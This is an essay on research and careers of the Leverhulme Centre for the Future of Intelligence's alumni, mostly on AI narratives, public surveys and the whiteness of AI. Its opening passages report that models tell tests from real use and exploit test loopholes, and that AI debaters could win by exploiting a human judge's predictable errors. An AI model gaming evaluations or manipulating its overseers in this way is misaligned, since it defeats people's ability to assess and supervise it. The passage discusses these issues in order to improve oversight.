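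Keeping test questions secret may not be enough to assess the newest models reliably. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its profile will be wrong, however well psychologists designed the tasks.

Konstantinos Voudouris applied psychology to a different problem, the human supervision of AI. He worked on Animal-AI at CFI as a student and research assistant (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, *Konstantinos Voudouris*), and later as a postdoctoral researcher. By February 2026 he was the cognitive scientist on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute. His 2026 Cambridge talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, dealt with how people can supervise AI more capable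 than they are. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judge picks the winner. Voudouris argued that if the judge makes predictable mistakes, the debaters can steer the argument towards them. An AI can then win by a trick, much as an agent might get through a badly designed maze.

He suggested using juries, which help only under certain conditions. Suppose three jurors vote independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority will be right about 78% of the time. But if a shared bias makes each juror right only 40% of the time on some subject, the majority will be right about 35% of the time. Adding jurors with the same bias would lower that figure further.

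There is much less evidence of alumni moving to funders. The Leverhulme Centre lists Andrew Snyder-Beattie as a "research exercise leader" from 2016 to 2019. He went on to make grants at Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, but he worked on biosecurity there, which has no obvious connection to the work described here.

### Should they have gone?

Shevlin, McGill and Burnell all went to the same company, and some people in AI safety think such moves are a mistake. In 2023, TIME reported Whittlestone's concern that many people working on AI safety and governance had jobs in industry, which left them open to conflicts of interest. She hoped to take extreme risks seriously without such a conflict herself. She had worked with some AI companies on safety policy, but they did not pay her salary.

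Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, went further in an October 2026 post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. One argument for leaving is that employees risk a lot by criticising their employer in public. Another is that respected safety researchers make a company look more responsible than it may be.

The usual argument for joining a company is that insiders have more evidence and more influence. Burnell and colleagues note that developers often don't disclose how new systems work, which makes it harder for outsiders to test them properly. A philosopher on the staff could object to a manipulative companion feature before its launch, while an academic might hear of it only afterwards. When Shevlin announced his move, he welcomed the "resources and urgency" of working inside a leading lab, according to NDTV's *Google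 DeepMind Hires 'Philosopher' To Work On Machine Consciousness*.

The argument about evidence is stronger than the one about influence, but the public benefits only if employees can publish what they find. Burnell's team published a method and asked for outside auditors to check both the tests and the results, which matters when a company is helping to choose how its own products are measured. The team has not yet published a profile of a Google model. There is even less support for the argument about influence, because there is no public example of Shevlin, McGill or Burnell changing what Google released. DeepMind already employed many safety researchers in 2025, when 60 members of parliament signed a letter expressing concern that it had broken international safety commitments in its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

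Staying at a university doesn't guarantee independence either. Shevlin's CV lists a personal gift of $50,000 from Google in 2022 for work on empathy in language models, four years before he joined DeepMind. His new job also gives CFI a conflict of interest, because he oversees its courses on AI ethics while working for one of the companies that students learn to scrutinise. Voudouris's move to the AI Security Institute gives him a chance to study advanced models closely without taking a company salary, though the institute depends heavily on developers' cooperation to see them before release.

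## What did Kanta Dihal and other scholars take to other universities?

Kanta Dihal left CFI in March 2023 for Imperial College London, one of the centre's partners. On her Imperial staff page, she describes herself as an associate professor who directs the MSc in Science Communication. She was promoted after December 2024, when Imperial's *Responsible AI Lecture Series* listed her as a lecturer. She remains an associate fellow of CFI.

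Dihal studied the stories people tell about science before she studied AI. Her Oxford doctorate was on how rival interpretations of quantum physics reach adults and children. She was still at Oxford when she spoke at the first workshop on AI narratives in May 2017, according to *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report that the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, produced with CFI. At CFI she studied the stories people tell about intelligent machines, mostly with Stephen Cave.

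### Four hopes and four fears

Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019) and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. People hope AI will let them live much longer (immortality), but fear losing their identity in the process (inhumanity). They hope for a life free of work (ease), but fear that nobody will need them (obsolescence). They hope machines will satisfy their desires (gratification), but fear that people will then stop needing each other (alienation). They hope for power over others (dominance), but fear that the machines providing it will turn on them (uprising).

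Whether a story tends towards the hope or the fear depends largely on who has control. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), Theodore, a lonely man going through a divorce, installs an operating system called Samantha, which sorts his email, laughs at his jokes and keeps him company when he can't sleep. He falls in love with it, and for a while he has everything that gratification promises. But other people are harder work than Samantha, so he has less reason to bother with them. Then he learns that Samantha is talking to thousands of other users and loves hundreds of them, and eventually it leaves. Samantha met his needs and never malfunctioned, but he never had any control over it.

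The scheme is a useful warning to anyone promoting AI, because a promise can remind people of the fear that goes with it. But it comes from English-language Western works, and it has no obvious place for undramatic problems, such as software that unfairly rejects loan applications.

### Asking the public

Cave, Coughlan and Dihal tested the scheme on the British public in *Scary Robots* (2019). A market research firm ran the online survey for the BBC, where Kate Coughlan worked. The survey had 1,078 respondents, weighted to represent the UK population.

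About 85% of respondents had heard of AI, and the researchers asked them to describe it as they would to a friend. Of the 622 who gave a description, 42% gave a plausible one, such as computers that learn or make decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. Respondents then read a short definition of AI and eight statements, one for each hope and fear, in random order. They said whether they had heard each idea before, rated their feelings about it from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and rated how likely it was to come true.

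| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Excited* | Concerned* | Thought it likely* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier (ease) | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Replace the need for humans (obsolescence) | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Let us live forever (immortality) | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Make us more machine than human (inhumanity) | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Become the perfect friend (gratification) | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
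| Become better company than people (alienation) | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Provide smarter weapons (dominance) | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Make computers more powerful than us (uprising) | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

*Scores of 8 to 10 count as excited or likely, and scores of 1 to 3 as concerned.

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. The perfect friend worried nearly three times as many people as it excited, although the statement describing it mentioned no drawback. Cave and colleagues suggest that respondents saw the fear behind the hope, as the pairing of hopes and fears would predict.

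The wording could explain some of this. A perfect friend is a much more extreme promise than an easier life, so people may have been reacting to the exaggeration. The obsolescence statement also mentioned relationships and socialising, which the researchers admit belonged under alienation. They also used a single scale from concern to excitement, so someone who felt a lot of both would probably have landed in the middle, alongside people who felt neither.

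The respondents also felt powerless. About 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one asked, "Who is going to ask me?"

All this was years before ChatGPT. Newer surveys use different questions, so we can't tell from them how far opinion has moved, but people are still anxious. In a King's College London survey covered by Euronews (2026), four in ten people thought AI had more disadvantages than advantages, and the researchers found real concern about entry-level jobs. Two-thirds wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development, according to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*. These worries fit the obsolescence category well, but they can also come from experience, such as seeing a firm stop hiring graduates, rather than from films.

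Some researchers now ask people about particular uses of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) calls treating AI as a single thing a basic weakness of existing research. For the institute's survey in November 2024, the social research organisation NatCen asked about applications in areas such as policing, healthcare and finance. A general question about "AI" would not reveal that someone welcomes software that reads cancer scans but objects to software that picks out suspects.

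### Why are so many robots white?

In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Cave and Dihal argued that people in the English-speaking West mostly imagine intelligent machines as white. They found the pattern in humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock pictures and films. White actors play the Terminator, the replicants of *Blade Runner* and Ava in *Ex Machina*.

Cave and Dihal cite an experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues recoloured pictures of one robot to match human skin tones. Between 53% and 70% of participants assigned the robot the race its colour suggested, even though they could have answered that race did not apply.

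The simplest explanation is that designers and film-makers, who are mostly white, create machines in their own image. Cave and Dihal think this explanation is incomplete, because the same industries have often given aliens the features of other races. Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, for example, is a caricature of an East Asian tyrant. They add two explanations. First, Western culture has long associated intelligence, professional work and power with white people, so people picture a machine with those qualities as white. Second, white robot servants let white people imagine a life of leisure without the women of colour who now do much of the domestic work.

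The comparison with aliens is a good argument because it shows that whiteness is not just a default for anything humanlike. The explanation about power also has some support, because even films modelled on slave revolts, such as *Blade Runner*, cast the rebels as white. The explanation about servants is much more speculative. It rests mainly on critics' readings of advertisements, memoirs and utopian fiction, and it is hard to find a white robot that only this explanation covers. Cave and Dihal call their methods qualitative and say all three explanations need further investigation.

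Cave and Dihal also suggest three harms. Pictures of white machines could reinforce the prejudice behind them, including among people who hire engineers. People might trust a machine that seems white over the person of colour it is judging. And public debate might focus on the risks to white professionals even though marginalised groups are likely to fare worse. They did not measure any of these effects.

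The philosopher Shelley Park accepted the general pattern but thought they had neglected gender. In *More than Skin Deep*, Park (2021) re-examined the top 18 stock images from one of their searches and found that 14 showed masculine figures, several posed like Rodin's *Thinker*. Yet commercial assistants such as Siri and Alexa mostly have female names and voices. Park argued that the designers of these assistants modelled them on idealised wives, daughters and secretaries rather than on themselves.

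Park also doubted that more diverse casting would help much. A Black actor voices Darth Vader, but the character represents the dark side. Kyoko, the Asian robot in *Ex Machina*, is a silent servant.

Cave and Dihal replied in *Race and AI* (2021) that portrayals can be varied without being diverse. White people and white-seeming machines get a wide range of roles, while people of colour get a few stereotyped ones. This reply accounts for Park's examples, but it makes the theory harder to refute. A brilliant white robot supports it, a foolish white robot counts as variety, and an Asian robot servant counts as a stereotype. A fairer test would be to choose a sample of films in advance and count how often each group gets each kind of role.

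### Stories from other cultures

The hopes and fears that Cave and Dihal had described came from one culture. From 2018 to 2022, Dihal led CFI's Global AI Narratives project, which looked at others. Her 2018 slides for the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, list planned workshops in Japan, Singapore, Africa, South America, South Asia and China. In 2023 she and Cave published an edited book on the subject, *Imagining AI*.

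Dihal described the main findings in her December 2024 talk at Imperial College London. People in much of the world imagine intelligent machines with bodies. But their views on what counts as an intelligent machine and what place it should have in society depend heavily on culture and country. As AI spreads from its American origins, many of these perspectives get pushed aside.

Japan is the standard example. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat and a friend to humans. Another Japanese favourite, Tetsujin-28, is a giant robot worked by remote control, so rebellion is hardly an issue. Cave and colleagues noted in *Scary Robots* that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about AI as a friend. If so, the British dislike of the perfect friend may come as much from culture as from any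 flaw in the idea.

Dihal said that stories may reflect attitudes as well as inspire them, and Japan differs from Britain in many other ways, including its large robotics industry. Comparing countries can't separate these causes, so it can't show that Doraemon made Japan fond of robots.

### Do stories change AI?

Cave and Dihal claimed in 2019 that perceptions of AI can influence how people develop, use and regulate it. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Narratives* page makes much the same claim about how people talk about technology. The significance of this claim depends on what counts as a narrative. The Royal Society report's definition includes news coverage and scientists' accounts of their work. Narratives in that sense are bound to influence policy, because ministers have few other ways to learn about a technology. The interesting claim is that stories like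 *The Terminator* change opinions, products or laws.

There is little evidence on how fiction affects public opinion of AI. Only 14 people in the *Scary Robots* survey mentioned fiction when describing AI, which Cave and colleagues considered too few to draw conclusions from. Respondents with lower incomes and less education were also less likely to have heard of an AI uprising, even though tabloids often illustrate AI news with the Terminator. The specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) named science fiction as the strongest influence on the public, but this was only their impression of what other people think. When the Royal Society asked the public about machine learning, people judged it by who would use it, who would benefit and whether a human was involved. Films may lead people to picture AI as a robot, for example, without determining whether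 they approve of it.

The evidence about products is mostly anecdotal. Cave and Dihal repeat an anecdote from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about a Black computer scientist who gave an app a white voice to avoid "friction" with users. A racial stereotype shaped that product, but the stereotype need not have come from a film. The Royal Society report mentions qualitative research suggesting that science fiction has a significant influence on AI researchers, and lists a large survey on the same question as future work.

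The evidence that fiction has changed laws is weaker still, and neither nuclear power nor genetically modified crops provides an example. Some participants at a Royal Society and CFI workshop on earlier technologies thought that fear of nuclear power had helped to create a culture of safety, but that fear began with the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, not with fiction. Opponents of genetically modified crops worried about corporate control as well as food safety.

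The narratives researchers did have a way to reach Parliament. In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK*, which describes AI in popular culture as "light-years away" from the more mundane reality. Many witnesses blamed Hollywood and sensational reporting for the public's fears. Those the committee cited on this included Will Slocombe of the University of Liverpool, who had spoken at the same 2017 workshop as Dihal. CFI also sent written evidence, mainly by Cave, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Dihal lists the House of Lords among the bodies she has advised, but gives no date or details.

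The committee heard from people in the project's circle and shared their diagnosis. The Royal Society report can't have been the reason, because it came out seven months later. *Scary Robots*, by Cave and colleagues, then cited the committee's view that hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" as evidence of a problem. That view rested largely on witnesses' opinions, so citing it gives the paper's claim more authority but adds little evidence for it.

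The committee also concluded that ministers should not intervene directly in media reporting on AI or promote an entirely positive view of the technology. The historian David Edgerton had warned the committee against trying to make people "embrace changes that are dictated from above".

That warning also applies to some of the narratives work. In announcing its report, the Royal Society called for more diverse portrayals of AI "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology". Public confidence is a good aim only if the technology deserves it. The report also suggested that human-like AI might take decades or centuries, if it was possible at all, and treated the more dramatic fears as a distraction from present problems. That judgement looks much weaker in 2026. People need a reliable forecast of what AI will do before they can say that a story distorts the truth about it,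 and literary scholars are no better placed than anyone else to make one.

### At Imperial and elsewhere

Dihal has taken the subject to Imperial mainly as a teacher. She teaches ethics and the social contexts of science. Her students are learning to communicate science, so they are among the Royal Society report's intended readers. Her 2023 publications on how films portray AI scientists continued her work with her co-authors Cave, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney. Her next book, *Stories in Superposition*, appears from its title to return to quantum physics.

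Beth Singler co-wrote the Royal Society report and has made short documentaries about AI. During the project, Singler was a research fellow at Homerton College, Cambridge, with a grant held by the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion, and so was a collaborator of CFI but not clearly an alumnus. According to CFI, Rune Nyrup, who wrote with Whittlestone about conflicting principles, and Karina Vold are both associate fellows, but that title doesn't show which ideas either of them took to other universities.
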